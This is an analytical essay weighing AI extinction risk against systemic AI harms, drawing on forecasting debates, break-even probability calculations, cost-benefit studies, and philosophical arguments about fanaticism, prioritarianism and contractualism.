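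Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the errors are mostly overestimates. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to someone who says 0% about an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to guess high. People who fear extinction are also more likely to take up AI safety research or forecasting. They acknowledge that forecasters might also have reasons to guess low, but set these aside because, in current debates, people use high estimates to justify restrictions on AI.

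Narayanan and Kapoor object to a government limiting people's freedom on the basis of an extinction forecast it cannot explain to them. They do not object to such forecasts as academic work or as a help to private decisions. They recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

Later results have undercut Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that anyone who did trust the numbers should trust the superforecasters more than the AI experts. When the institute checked the tournament's early questions, the superforecasters were no more accurate overall than the experts, and they had underestimated AI progress by more.

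### Replies to the argument

Narayanan and Kapoor write that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. A reader who accepted most of their essay asked in a comment how they can know this if nobody can estimate that risk. The reader also thought that a good policy should help if the risk turns out to be high, not only if it is negligible. This reply is strong because a policy that does some good in a safe world may be far too weak in a dangerous one, and a government cannot decide how much to spend on the dangerous case without some idea of how likely it is.

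Molly Hickman, one of the tournament's researchers, argues that people who refuse to give a number still make forecasts, but in vaguer words such as "negligible", which different readers understand very differently. Numbers also make it easier to see when opinion is changing. Before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, the Metaculus crowd's estimate of the chance of an invasion before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February, when some commentators were still writing that there would be no invasion.

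The Ukrainian example shows that forecasts of unusual events can be useful, but the forecasters there had fresh evidence every day and an answer within weeks. Forecasters of extinction by 2100 have neither. Hickman's case is stronger on communication than on accuracy. A minister who learns that one adviser means 10% by "unlikely" and another means one in a million has learned something important about their disagreement, even if both estimates are wrong.

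Another reader raised a difficulty that also affects the Delphi study. To choose a policy, a government needs to know how much the policy would change the risk, so it needs a baseline without the policy. Climate scientists can describe a world in which nobody tries to cut emissions, but the baseline for AI is unclear because companies try to make their systems reliable and controllable anyway, simply to sell them. Two experts considering the Delphi study's "business as usual" scenario could therefore imagine quite different amounts of ordinary safety work continuing.

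### Forecasts of systemic harm under the same standard

Even if Narayanan and Kapoor's test rules out forecasts of extinction, it does not rule out forecasts of many of the harms they put first. The FBI publishes cybercrime losses every year, statistical agencies regularly measure wages and unemployment, and researchers grade countries on how democratic they are. A forecaster can therefore extrapolate from past cases and soon check the forecast against the result. Narayanan and Kapoor say that forecasts of AI's economic, social and political effects could be useful to governments, although they are harder to define and measure.

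The most serious systemic harms are harder to forecast. The Delphi study lists power centralization, along with misalignment, among the risks that have no historical record from which to start an estimate, and its experts disagreed most about risks of this kind. No government has yet used advanced AI to make itself permanently impossible to remove. Past dictatorships offer some guidance, but they all depended on soldiers, officials and workers who could refuse to cooperate, and AI might remove that check. A forecast of such lock-in by 2100 would have no close reference class or tested theory to draw on, and there would be no way to measure the forecasters' skill.

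Systemic harms are also hard to attribute to AI. If trust in the news falls by ten points over the next decade, economists and political scientists may argue for years about how much of the fall AI caused. A forecaster could predict the fall correctly but be wrong about the cause, in which case a policy aimed at AI would do little to restore trust.

The standard therefore separates measurable, recurring harms from unprecedented ones, and each side of the ranking includes both kinds. Small AI-assisted cyberattacks are as easy to count as job losses, and permanent tyranny is about as hard to forecast as extinction. A proponent who applies the standard consistently can cite forecasts of unemployment or fraud but must give up numerical claims about lock-in.

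The 2024 argument also creates a problem for the proponents' main reason for the ranking, that catastrophe is less likely than systemic harm. If nobody can estimate the chance of extinction well enough to justify restricting AI, nobody can show that it is low enough to rank extinction below systemic harm. Narayanan and Kapoor's higher burden of proof applies only to restrictions, so it does not support the ranking.

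## How small the chance of catastrophe must be

Even if nobody can estimate the chance of catastrophe, Narayanan and Kapoor's readers can still calculate how small it would have to be for the ranking to hold. The answer is the break-even probability, above which work on preventing catastrophe does more expected good than equally costly work on systemic harms. The calculation doesn't require counting people who are not yet born.

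### Deriving the break-even probability

Suppose a government can afford only one of two programmes, which cost the same. One reduces systemic harm and does as much good as saving H lives. The other works against a catastrophe that has a probability p of killing N people, and it removes a fraction r of that probability. Without this programme, the expected number of deaths is p × N. The programme lowers that number by r × p × N, so this is how many lives it saves on average. The two programmes tie when H = r × p × N, and solving for p gives the break-even probability:

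p* = H / (r × N)

If H is 1 million, N is 8 billion (roughly everyone alive) and r is 1%, then p* is 1 million divided by 80 million, or 1.25%. These inputs are only illustrative, and p* depends heavily on r.

| Share of the risk the programme removes (r) | Break-even probability (p*) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.125% |
| 1% | 1.25% |
| 0.1% | 12.5% |

Because the formula multiplies r by p, a tenfold error in r matters as much as a tenfold error in p. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put p at 0.38% and the median AI expert put it at 3%. If r is 1%, the superforecaster should fund the systemic programme and the expert should fund the work against catastrophe. If r is 10%, both should fund the work against catastrophe, and if r is 0.1%, both should fund the systemic programme. The participants spent months arguing about p, but agreeing on r might have been enough to settle which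 work to fund.

H is the hardest input to set, because it means deciding how many lives a loss of trust or political freedom is worth. US government agencies commonly value a life at about $10 million. At that value, H = 1 million means benefits of $10 trillion, which only an extraordinarily successful programme could achieve. With H at 100,000 and r at 1%, the break-even probability falls to 0.125%. If the catastrophe would kill 800 million people instead of 8 billion, the original 1.25% rises to 12.5%.

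The formula can show whether a person's beliefs are consistent. Someone might think that catastrophe has a 5% chance, that a programme could remove 1% of that risk, and that an equally costly systemic programme does as much good as saving 1 million lives. On those beliefs, the work against catastrophe saves 4 million lives on average, so this person cannot also believe that the systemic programme saves more. Unless they have a reason not to go by expected lives, they have to change one of these beliefs, though the arithmetic doesn't show which one is false.

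The p in the formula is also an average of the values a person considers possible, weighted by how likely each is, and it can be far from the most likely value. Suppose a minister is 90% sure that the chance of catastrophe is 0.1%, but thinks there is a 10% probability that it is 20%. The average is about 2.1%, which is above 1.25%.

*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, by Bates, shows how large this gap can be. Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk about six steps that would all have to occur before an out-of-control AI caused an existential catastrophe. Multiplying the average answers gave a risk of 18.7%. Bates then modelled the uncertainty about each step and concluded that the true risk is more likely than not below 3%, with a best estimate of 1.6%. Because all six steps must occur, a single unlikely step makes the catastrophe unlikely. Most combinations of plausible answers therefore give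 a low risk, and a few give a very high one.

A sceptic who cited Bates's result in support of the ranking would be overlooking the few high-risk combinations, which still count towards the average. Narayanan and Kapoor's "median outcome" likewise leaves out the worst cases. Bates also says that a low risk is not negligible, and that most cost-effective work against it would still be cost-effective if the risk were low. Bates mainly advises funders to spend more on finding out whether the risk is high or low.

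### The thresholds in Narayanan and Kapoor's own writing

Narayanan and Kapoor would make preventing extinction a top priority if a sound estimate put its probability at 10%. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* also contains two lower thresholds, one of which is 1%. They write that even this risk has "drastic" implications because billions of lives are at stake. Governments would have to spend many times more on prevention and consider stopping AI development altogether.

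Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called her outlook techno-optimistic because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. In an aside, Narayanan and Kapoor comment that this is about a thousand times more than they would be comfortable calling techno-optimist, which puts their own limit for the label at about 0.015%, or 1 in 6,700.

The table below applies the illustrative inputs (H = 1 million and N = 8 billion) to these three figures. Its last column gives the share of the risk that the programme against catastrophe would have to remove to do as much good as the programme against systemic harms.

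| Chance of catastrophe | What Narayanan and Kapoor attach to it | Expected deaths | Share to remove for a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | A top priority for society | 800 million | 0.125% |
| 1% | Drastic policy implications | 80 million | 1.25% |
| 0.015% | The upper limit of techno-optimism | 1.2 million | 83% |

Someone who believed the lowest figure could rank systemic harms first almost regardless of how well the other programme worked, but someone who believed 1% could do so only if that programme removed less than an eightieth of the risk.

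The three figures show that Narayanan and Kapoor think it matters enormously whether the true chance of catastrophe is nearer 0.015% or 1%. But it would be unfair to treat all three as commitments. The 1% passage describes what follows if policymakers multiply outcomes by their probabilities, which the two men advise against in this case, and the remark about Khan concerns a label.

Narayanan and Kapoor name another threshold, which does not mention catastrophe. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance that AI would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor write that if they thought this would happen, they would support making the safe transition to such AI a global priority. They accept the forecast as worded, but object that the question measures only performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They could therefore change their priorities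 without estimating extinction risk, if they came to expect machines that could match people at real work.

Thresholds like these are easy to misread because people attach the same percentage to different events. According to *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, precautions are called for if there is even a 1% chance that, within a decade, people develop technology that nobody can be confident humanity would survive. A person could put the chance of that at 30% and still put the chance of extinction at 1%.

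### Whether refusing to give a number avoids the problem

Suppose a minister must choose between the two programmes and funds the systemic one, but declines to estimate p. If the minister wants to save as many lives as possible on average and accepts the illustrative inputs with r at 1%, the choice makes sense only if p is below 1.25%, so the minister has assumed an upper limit without stating it.

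A range can sometimes replace a single number. Suppose the minister will say only that p is between 0.01% and 5%. If r is 0.1%, the break-even probability is 12.5%, which is above the whole range, so the systemic programme is expected to save more lives and the minister doesn't need a more precise estimate. If r is 1%, the break-even probability falls inside the range, so comparing expected lives doesn't settle the choice and the minister needs some other rule.

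In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor urge policymakers to prefer robust policies, which remain helpful, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. They call for policies that suit a range of risk estimates, and Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, asks what range they had in mind. She also asks how much restricting AI would increase existential risk, as they claim it would.

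Robustness is a sensible way to judge one policy at a time. Early-warning systems and legal protection for whistleblowers probably pass. Robustness is less useful for ranking policies, because better security at AI laboratories and better retraining for displaced workers might both pass when the budget covers only one of them. The earlier condition that a policy must do some good even if the risk is negligible also favours one side, because a programme that helps only if AI turns out to be dangerous fails it however likely the danger is. A government that applied this condition strictly would be acting as if p were zero.

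The two men also recommend some measures that do not meet their own standard. They want governments, cautiously and for now, to promote competition among AI developers, including by encouraging the open release of models. They acknowledge that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and they want governments to be ready to change course. A policy that would do harm in one possible future makes sense only if that future is unlikely enough, so their advice depends on a rough upper limit on its probability, which they never state.

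There are still two cases in which p may not matter. In one, the systemic programme itself makes catastrophe less likely, as Narayanan believes a free press and fair labour markets would. If it removes a fraction s of the risk, only the difference between r and s counts, and the break-even probability becomes H / ((r − s) × N). With r at 1% and s at 0.5%, it doubles to 2.5%. If s is at least as large as r, the systemic programme ranks higher however likely catastrophe is.

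In the other case, the programme against catastrophe achieves nothing or backfires, so r is zero or negative. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect this of nonproliferation, the policy of keeping powerful AI models in few hands. In either case, someone could defend the ranking without estimating p, but only for particular pairs of programmes, and only with good evidence about what each one does.

### What cost-benefit models recommend

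Governments already do similar calculations for road safety and pollution. Their economists estimate how much people will pay for a small reduction in their own risk of death. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to save one life on average. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply the method to catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people. They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risk over the next 100 years: 10% for AI, 5% for nuclear war and 3% for engineered pandemics. These combine to about 17%, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. Shulman and Thornley then suppose that the United States spends $400 billion on preventive measures that lower the coming decade's risk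 by 0.1 percentage points. This makes r in the break-even formula about 5%.

On these assumptions, the measures save about 181,500 American lives on average. Shulman and Thornley value each life at $7 million and discount the total by 7% a year because the benefit comes later. This gives a benefit of $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans alive today. They regard these inputs as cautious. With a 0.5-point reduction in risk, $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

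The reduction of 0.1 percentage points is the weakest part of the argument. Shulman and Thornley defend it mainly by saying that the measures would prevent a global catastrophe in at least one of every 1,000 ways the decade might go. If the true reduction were half as large, the cautious calculation would give benefits of $323 billion, less than the cost. The calculation is also weak evidence about misalignment, because they allow only up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance, and most of the money goes to defences against pandemics.

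Their case for the pandemic measures has firmer support. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and a pandemic that bad has happened about once a century. Lowering the yearly chance from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the measures would cost. This argument relies on how often such pandemics have occurred and needs no estimate of the chance of extinction. It comes close to meeting Narayanan and Kapoor's standard for a justified probability, and it supports some of the work that people recommend against catastrophic misuse of AI.

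A programme can pass a cost-benefit test and still not deserve to come first. If the catastrophe would kill 5 billion people, Shulman and Thornley's cautious inputs imply a cost of about $80,000 per life saved worldwide. A systemic programme that did as much good as saving one life for every $50,000 spent would be a better use of the money.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) considers only AI. Jones, an economist at Stanford, notes that at $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average American. That is more than a year's economic output per person, about $85,000. He models a one-time 1% risk of extinction, arriving after ten years. He assumes that spending can remove at most half of that risk, and that spending a full year's gross domestic product would remove half of the removable part.

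Given those assumptions, Jones finds it best to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. For comparison, the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to COVID-19. Jones then ran 10 million simulations, varying the other main inputs and setting the risk between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the simulations it was zero.

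By Jones's simple approximation, the best spending is zero when the product of three numbers is below 1. These are the fraction of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would remove (0.5), the number of years of spending (10), and the amount people would pay to eliminate the removable risk, in years of GDP (0.6). With these original inputs, the product is 3. Lowering the risk from 1% to 0.1% reduces it to 0.3, and making the spending five times less effective instead reduces it to 0.6. With everything else unchanged, spending stops being worthwhile when the risk is below about 0.3%.

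Nobody knows how much a year's GDP would improve AI safety, so the 15.8% should not be taken literally. Jones's zeros may also be too pessimistic, because the first billion dollars spent on a neglected problem often pay for the cheapest improvements. The main limitation for the ranking is that Jones compares prevention with ordinary consumption. Even if Americans would do better to spend 8% of GDP on AI safety than on cars and holidays, they might do better still to spend some of it on reducing inequality.

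### Thorstad's objections to very large estimates

Some writers reach a far lower break-even probability by counting everyone who might ever live. The philosopher Nick Bostrom assumed that the Earth could support 10,000 trillion future lives and concluded that lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would do at least as much good as saving 100 million lives. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that figures like this are far too high, even for someone who believes that every additional happy life makes the world better.

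In the simplest model in *High risk, low reward*, every century has the same value and the same chance q of extinction. If humanity survives this century, it can expect 1/q centuries' worth of value in total, including this one. Reducing this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of survival by f × q. The product of the two is f, so the reduction is worth f centuries of human life whatever the level of risk. For example, halving the risk is worth half a century whether the risk is 20% or 2%. When the risk is higher, the same fractional reduction prevents more of it, but humanity can also expect a shorter future afterwards.

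Reducing this century's risk by a tenth is worth much more if the danger is high now but will soon fall for good. Suppose the risk is 20% a century for two centuries and then drops to 0.01%. The reduction is then worth 160 centuries, compared with only three if the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries. Thorstad doubts that the danger will fall so far so soon, but in a footnote he sets aside the possibility that advanced AI could itself end the dangerous period, which is a large omission for a debate about AI. Someone who gave the two-century scenario only a 10% chance would still value the reduction at 16 centuries or more.

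Thorstad (2023) calculates in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that humanity would need an extinction risk below about two in a million per century to have even a 1-in-100-million chance of lasting a billion years. Bostrom's apparently tiny reduction would therefore require an enormous fall from the 15% to 20% per century that many of the same writers estimate. Thorstad also revises an earlier estimate that a $250 billion biosecurity programme would save future years of life for between 13 cents and $1,600 each. If total extinction risk is 20% per century and the programme lowers it only in this century, the cost rises to between $250 and $3.1 million per year of life, compared with about $100 for the best global health charities.

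*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, objects that the background risk may be much lower than his examples suggest. It cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who thinks a widely used figure of 0.1% a year is at least ten times too high. A lower background risk means a longer expected future, so removing any particular danger becomes more valuable. Thorstad's models also imply this, so the dispute is mainly about how high the background risk is.

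Thorstad's corrections do not change the break-even probability for people now alive, because that calculation excludes future people. They also support the ranking less than they may seem to. Thorstad cites projections that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born if birth rates stay low. That is far fewer than 10^16, but still about three times the present population. Counting 25 billion future people equally with the 8 billion alive today would lower the break-even probability from 1.25% to about 0.3% when r is 1%.

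## Arguments against letting tiny probabilities decide

Thorstad's corrections lower the estimated value of preventing extinction, but they don't settle whether anyone should follow such calculations when the probabilities are tiny. Many philosophers think no one should. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly object to the case for putting the risk of extinction from AI first, comparing it to Pascal's wager. If their objection holds, a proponent of the ranking might be able to dismiss that case without estimating the risk.

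### From future generations to fanaticism

Suppose a government can either save a million people for certain or lower the chance of human extinction by one in a billion. If only the 8 billion people alive today count, the second option saves eight lives on average, so the first is clearly better. If future generations also count, the second looks ten times better, because a billionth of Bostrom's 10^16 future lives is 10 million. Thorstad, in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, quotes Bostrom's remark that even the 10^16 figure leaves out space settlement and minds that run on computers.

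In all but one case in a billion, a government that followed this reasoning would lose a million lives and make no difference to humanity's survival. Decision theorists call a theory fanatical if it implies that any chance of a prize, however tiny, is better than any certain good, however large, provided the prize is big enough. Ordinary expected-value reasoning is fanatical whenever there is no limit to the size of the prize.

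Bostrom also wrote the best-known attack on this way of thinking, *Pascal's mugging* (2009). In it, a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet, promising to bring back far more money the next day. Pascal refuses, because the more the man promises, the less Pascal believes him. The mugger then claims to have magical powers and offers extra days of happy life instead. Pascal puts the chance that the man has these powers and will keep his word at one in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to him, so the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion of them. That offer is worth 100 happy days on average, so Pascal hands over his wallet.

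The historical Pascal argued that even a slight chance of an eternity in heaven outweighs what a person gives up by believing in God. The mugger's offer is finite, so nobody can dismiss the problem as a puzzle about infinity. The later *Pascal’s Mugger Strikes Again* is set in a present-day pub, where the mugger wants a pint. He can appeal to the long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday act will affect humanity's fate, so he doesn't need to claim magical powers. This version is more awkward for people who study existential risk, because they already accept most of its premises.

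### Three ways to block the conclusion

The most direct response is to ignore very small probabilities. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed this in 1714, and the philosopher Bradley Monton defends it in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*. Monton would treat such probabilities as zero however much is at stake. He argues that people who accept every favourable long shot will very probably end up poor and close to death for no good reason, because life is too short to repeat the gambles until they win one. The naturalist Buffon, who held a similar view in the eighteenth century, put the cut-off at 1 in 10,000.

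Any rule that ignores probabilities below a cut-off has awkward consequences. Whether an outcome's probability falls below the cut-off depends on how finely someone describes the outcome. A person might have a 50% chance of ten more happy years, but each exact course those years could take is far less likely than one in a billion. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, avoid this problem by ignoring the best and worst ends of the whole range of outcomes instead of particular outcomes. Even then, a chance just below the cut-off of creating 10^80 good lives counts for less than a chance just above it of creating one good life.

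A second remedy is to put a ceiling on value, which economists call bounded utility. If no outcome can be worth more than a trillion lives, a one-in-a-billion chance is worth at most 1,000 lives, so saving a million people is worth far more. But the value of helping anyone then depends on how close the world already is to the ceiling. Beckstead and Thomas point out that if enough good things had happened in remote galaxies long ago, lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty today would hardly matter. Someone who ranks inequality above extinction would find that hard to accept.

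The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, risk-weighted expected utility, changes how much weight each probability gets but not how much each outcome is valued. A cautious person gives extra weight to bad outcomes, for example by squaring the chance of a good one. A one-in-a-billion chance then has a weight of one in 10^18, so a gamble on saving 10^16 lives is worth only a hundredth of a life. But raising the prize to 10^25 lives makes the gamble worth 10 million lives. As Beckstead and Thomas note, Buchak's theory avoids fanaticism only if value also has a ceiling.

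Caution can strengthen the case for preventing extinction. The mugger offers a tiny chance of something wonderful, whereas a programme against extinction slightly improves a chance of survival that may already be high. Suppose humanity has a 90% chance of surviving, and a cautious government squares that chance to get a weight of 81%. Raising the chance by one in a billion raises the weight by about 1.8 in a billion. As long as extinction is the worst outcome, this government would value the programme almost twice as much as one that calculated expected value in the ordinary way.

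### The costs of rejecting fanaticism

Beckstead and Thomas show that the difficulties extend beyond these three remedies. They imagine a person on their deathbed who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. He then offers a hundred years at 99.9% of that probability, and so on. Each trade seems excellent, because the prize grows tenfold and the chance falls by only a thousandth. After 50,000 trades the ticket promises 10^50,000 years but has less than a 1 in 10^21 chance of working, and the person dies that night.

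Anyone who thinks the last ticket is worse than the first has two choices. They can refuse one of the trades, which means that at some point no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for a tiny loss of probability. Or they can deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A must be better than C.

Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, accepts that refusing one trade may seem a minor drawback and offers another argument, based on uncertainty about events that nobody can affect. *Tiny probabilities of great value*, a guide to the debate, explains a simpler version that also works with small numbers. Suppose someone can create one happy life for certain or take a 28% chance of creating four. The same chance event also determines how many happy lives, from zero to three, will exist on a distant planet.

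| Chance | Lives on the distant planet | Total with the certain life | Total with the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28% | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 24% | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 24% | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 24% | 3 | 4 | 3 |

Both choices give a 24% chance of two lives in total and a 24% chance of three. The gamble also gives a 28% chance of four lives and a 24% chance of one, and choosing the certain life swaps those two chances. Almost everyone would agree that the gamble's better spread of totals makes it the better choice overall. If events on a planet that nobody can influence should not affect the decision, the gamble must also be better when considered alone. The same reasoning applies to a prize of a billion lives with a chance only just above one in a billion, provided the range of possibilities on the planet is wide enough.

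In Wilkinson's own version, the uncertainty is about how well life went in the Indus Valley civilisation of the Bronze Age. While unsure of this, some people who reject fanaticism would have to prefer the long shot, even though they would know that years of research would end that preference, whatever the research found. Wilkinson considers this more absurd than fanaticism itself.

Fanaticism has similar problems. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, finds that the general principles behind the two arguments are inconsistent with fanaticism, and that only restricted versions of them support it. Beckstead and Thomas add that a fanatic must prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite good, as in Pascal's original wager. A proponent of the ranking can therefore reasonably reject fanaticism, though doing so has real drawbacks.

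### The comparison with Pascal's wager

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor apply the comparison to people who give extinction an unimaginably large negative value because it would prevent all future lives. On that view, they write, preventing extinction should be everyone's top priority all the time. They believe this idea strongly influences people who work on AI safety. Their complaint is fair against an argument that counts 10^16 future lives, because almost any probability would support the conclusion, and new evidence about AI could hardly change it.

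However, most estimates in the AI debate are far higher than the mugger's, typically between about 0.1% and 10%. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 lay between 0.25% and 12%. Even 0.1% is ten times Buffon's cut-off, which is high as cut-offs go. The 0.015% that Narayanan and Kapoor offered as their limit for calling someone a techno-optimist is also above Buffon's cut-off.

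People sometimes ignore risks of this size, but rarely for good reasons. Wilkinson cites an experiment in which subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. In another, many respondents thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. A government that reasoned like this about floods or epidemics would be negligent.

The case for preventing a catastrophe may not depend on counting future generations either. The break-even formula shows that, counting only people alive today, a programme that removes a hundredth of the risk does more good than saving a million people if the risk is 10%, but not if it is 0.1%. In Pascal's wager, by contrast, any probability above zero gives the same result.

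### The chance that an effort succeeds

A catastrophe can be fairly likely even though any particular effort is very unlikely to prevent it. If the risk is 10% and a programme removes a hundredth of that, the programme has a 1 in 1,000 chance of averting the catastrophe. If 10,000 people contribute equally, each person's share is 1 in 10 million. Someone who rejects long shots could therefore take the danger seriously and still see little point in working on it.

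A cut-off does not automatically rule out this work. The probabilities of extinction and survival are both well above the cut-off whether or not the programme goes ahead, so the person would have to ignore the small difference that their work makes to them. If all 10,000 contributors did this, nobody would do the work, and the world would lose a 1-in-1,000 chance of avoiding the catastrophe. *Pascal's mugging*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares work on existential risk with voting, because one vote hardly ever decides an election, but few people regard voters as victims of a mugging.

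The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill make a similar comparison with seatbelts and helmets, which people sensibly wear although the chance of needing them on any one journey is tiny. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* accepts the comparison but denies that it justifies unlimited sacrifices for a one-in-a-million chance of a very large benefit. This seems right, since fastening a seatbelt takes two seconds, and a small chance can justify a small sacrifice without justifying the loss of a million lives.

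For the ranking, the programme's 1-in-1,000 chance matters more than each employee's share of it, because a government decides whether to fund the whole programme. Work on each kind of harm also includes both likely and unlikely efforts. A retraining course helps some of the people who take it almost at once, but one campaigner for a new competition law will probably make no difference to whether it passes. A general distrust of long shots would therefore favour some work on systemic harms over other such work, as well as over work on catastrophe.

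### Using a cut-off without an estimate

A cut-off can support the ranking only for someone who believes the relevant probability lies below it. That belief is an estimate, because it sets an upper limit on the risk, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to extinction probabilities applies to it too. Someone who declines to give any figure therefore has no basis for applying the cut-off.

Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* argues that people sometimes have good reason to round a very low probability to zero, because their evidence is too coarse to fix such small numbers. Similarly, a cook whose scale measures to the nearest gram may treat a grain of salt as weighing nothing. But forecasters of AI risk have much less precise evidence. They cannot tell a probability of one in a million from one of 5%, and that uncertainty gives them no reason to treat the risk as zero.

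Rejecting fanaticism defeats the most ambitious case against the ranking, which is that preventing extinction must come first however unlikely extinction is. Someone who believes that the risk is 1% and that a government can cut it substantially can still oppose the ranking without that argument.

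## Justice-based arguments for putting present harms first

Expected-value reasoning, with or without a cut-off for tiny probabilities, adds up lives and counts each one equally. Many people who care about inequality reject that method because they think it also matters who bears a harm, whether someone is responsible for it, and who decided that it could wait. If any of these considerations outweighs the total, present harms might rank first whatever the chance of catastrophe.

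### Extra weight for the worse off

Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit matters more the worse off the person who receives it. Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* expresses this by applying a function to each person's welfare and adding up the results. The function rises with welfare, but more and more slowly, as the square root does. If a poor person's lifetime welfare goes from 16 units to 25, its square root goes from 4 to 5. The same nine-unit gain for someone who already has 100 raises the square root by only 0.44, so the poor person's gain counts for more than twice as much.

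This weighting favours work against inequality, but extinction would kill poor people too. In a hypothetical town, 500 people have a lifetime welfare of 16 and 500 have 100. One programme would raise ten of the poor from 16 to 25. Another would reduce the chance of a catastrophe that would cut everyone's life short, leaving the poor with 4 and the better-off with 25.

| | Plain welfare | Square roots |
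|---|---|---|
| Gain from the programme against inequality | 90 | 10 |
| Loss from the catastrophe | 43,500 | 3,500 |
| Cut in the chance of catastrophe needed for a tie | 0.21 percentage points | 0.29 percentage points |

The weighting strengthens the case for the inequality programme only slightly, and the council still has to know how much the other programme would reduce the risk. A steeper weighting could even favour preventing the catastrophe, because a poor person who dies young ends up with less than one who reaches old age. A prioritarian therefore needs an estimate of the risk as much as anyone else does. Greaves and MacAskill argue in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) that their case for putting the far future first also holds when the worse off get priority.

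Mogensen describes an awkward consequence of objecting to inequality itself and not only to poverty. Suppose one person has a welfare of 10 and another has 20, and then 998 more people come into existence with 20 each. The person with 10 is now worse off than 999 others. If the badness of inequality is the sum of all such gaps, each new generation adds to it, and if nothing else mattered, it would be best for humanity to have no more children. Egalitarians can use an average measure instead, or accept that total welfare matters as well, in which case they have to weigh equality against the chance that everyone dies.

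The political philosopher John Rawls held that people may tolerate an injustice only to avoid a greater one. His rule puts justice ahead of welfare without weighing one against the other, but it doesn't put systemic harms ahead of catastrophic misuse. A terrorist who kills millions of people with an engineered virus also commits an injustice, and it is far greater than the injustice of using a biased hiring tool.

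### Comparing complaints one at a time

Contractualism departs more sharply from adding up harms and benefits across people. In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is right only if it is allowed by a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. People may object to a principle only because of how it affects them, and different people's objections cannot be combined. Someone who can either cure many people's headaches or save one life must compare each headache with the death separately, so saving the life comes first however many people have headaches.

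Elizabeth Finneron-Burns applies contractualism to extinction in *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2020). She considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of births, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatise them. A contractualist can accept only the last two, because people who never exist have no complaint. Beard and Kaczmarek reply in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (2020) that contractualism itself does not rule out a claim to be brought into existence. If Finneron-Burns is right, a contractualist can dismiss Bostrom's 10^16 future lives without estimating any probability.

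The 8 billion people alive today can still complain about the risk of extinction. If the chance of extinction is 1%, each of them faces a 1% risk of death. On the valuation Jones used, avoiding that risk is worth about $100,000 to the average American. Most people who lose some income or privacy to AI have a weaker complaint.

However, even if people have a complaint about a risk, the strength of their claim to a particular programme depends on how much it would lower that risk, as Curran points out in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*. A programme that removes a hundredth of a 1% risk improves each person's chance of survival by 1 in 10,000, which is worth about $1,000 on the same valuation. It would save 800,000 lives on average, but contractualism does not allow the small improvements to be added up. If an equally costly programme would save a worker from years of unemployment,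 that worker has a stronger claim than any one of the 8 billion people at risk.

This defence of the ranking doesn't depend on the chance of catastrophe. A programme that removes a hundredth of the risk can improve each person's chance of survival by at most one percentage point, however likely the catastrophe is. But the defence requires confidence that every available programme would have only a slight effect. Halving a 10% risk would improve each person's chance of survival by five points, and few losses of income would outweigh that.

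In *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk*, Curran (2022) describes a philanthropist who can either pay for a treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or fund research on AI security. A country of 100 million people faces a one-in-a-million chance of an AI catastrophe that would kill them all, and the research would halve that chance. This would save 50 lives on average but improve each citizen's chance of survival by only 1 in 2 million. If the citizens' risks were independent, the philanthropist could expect about 50 fewer deaths and could use that to justify the choice to the patients. But in this case either everyone in the country dies or nobody does, so the philanthropist can be almost certain that the research will save no one.

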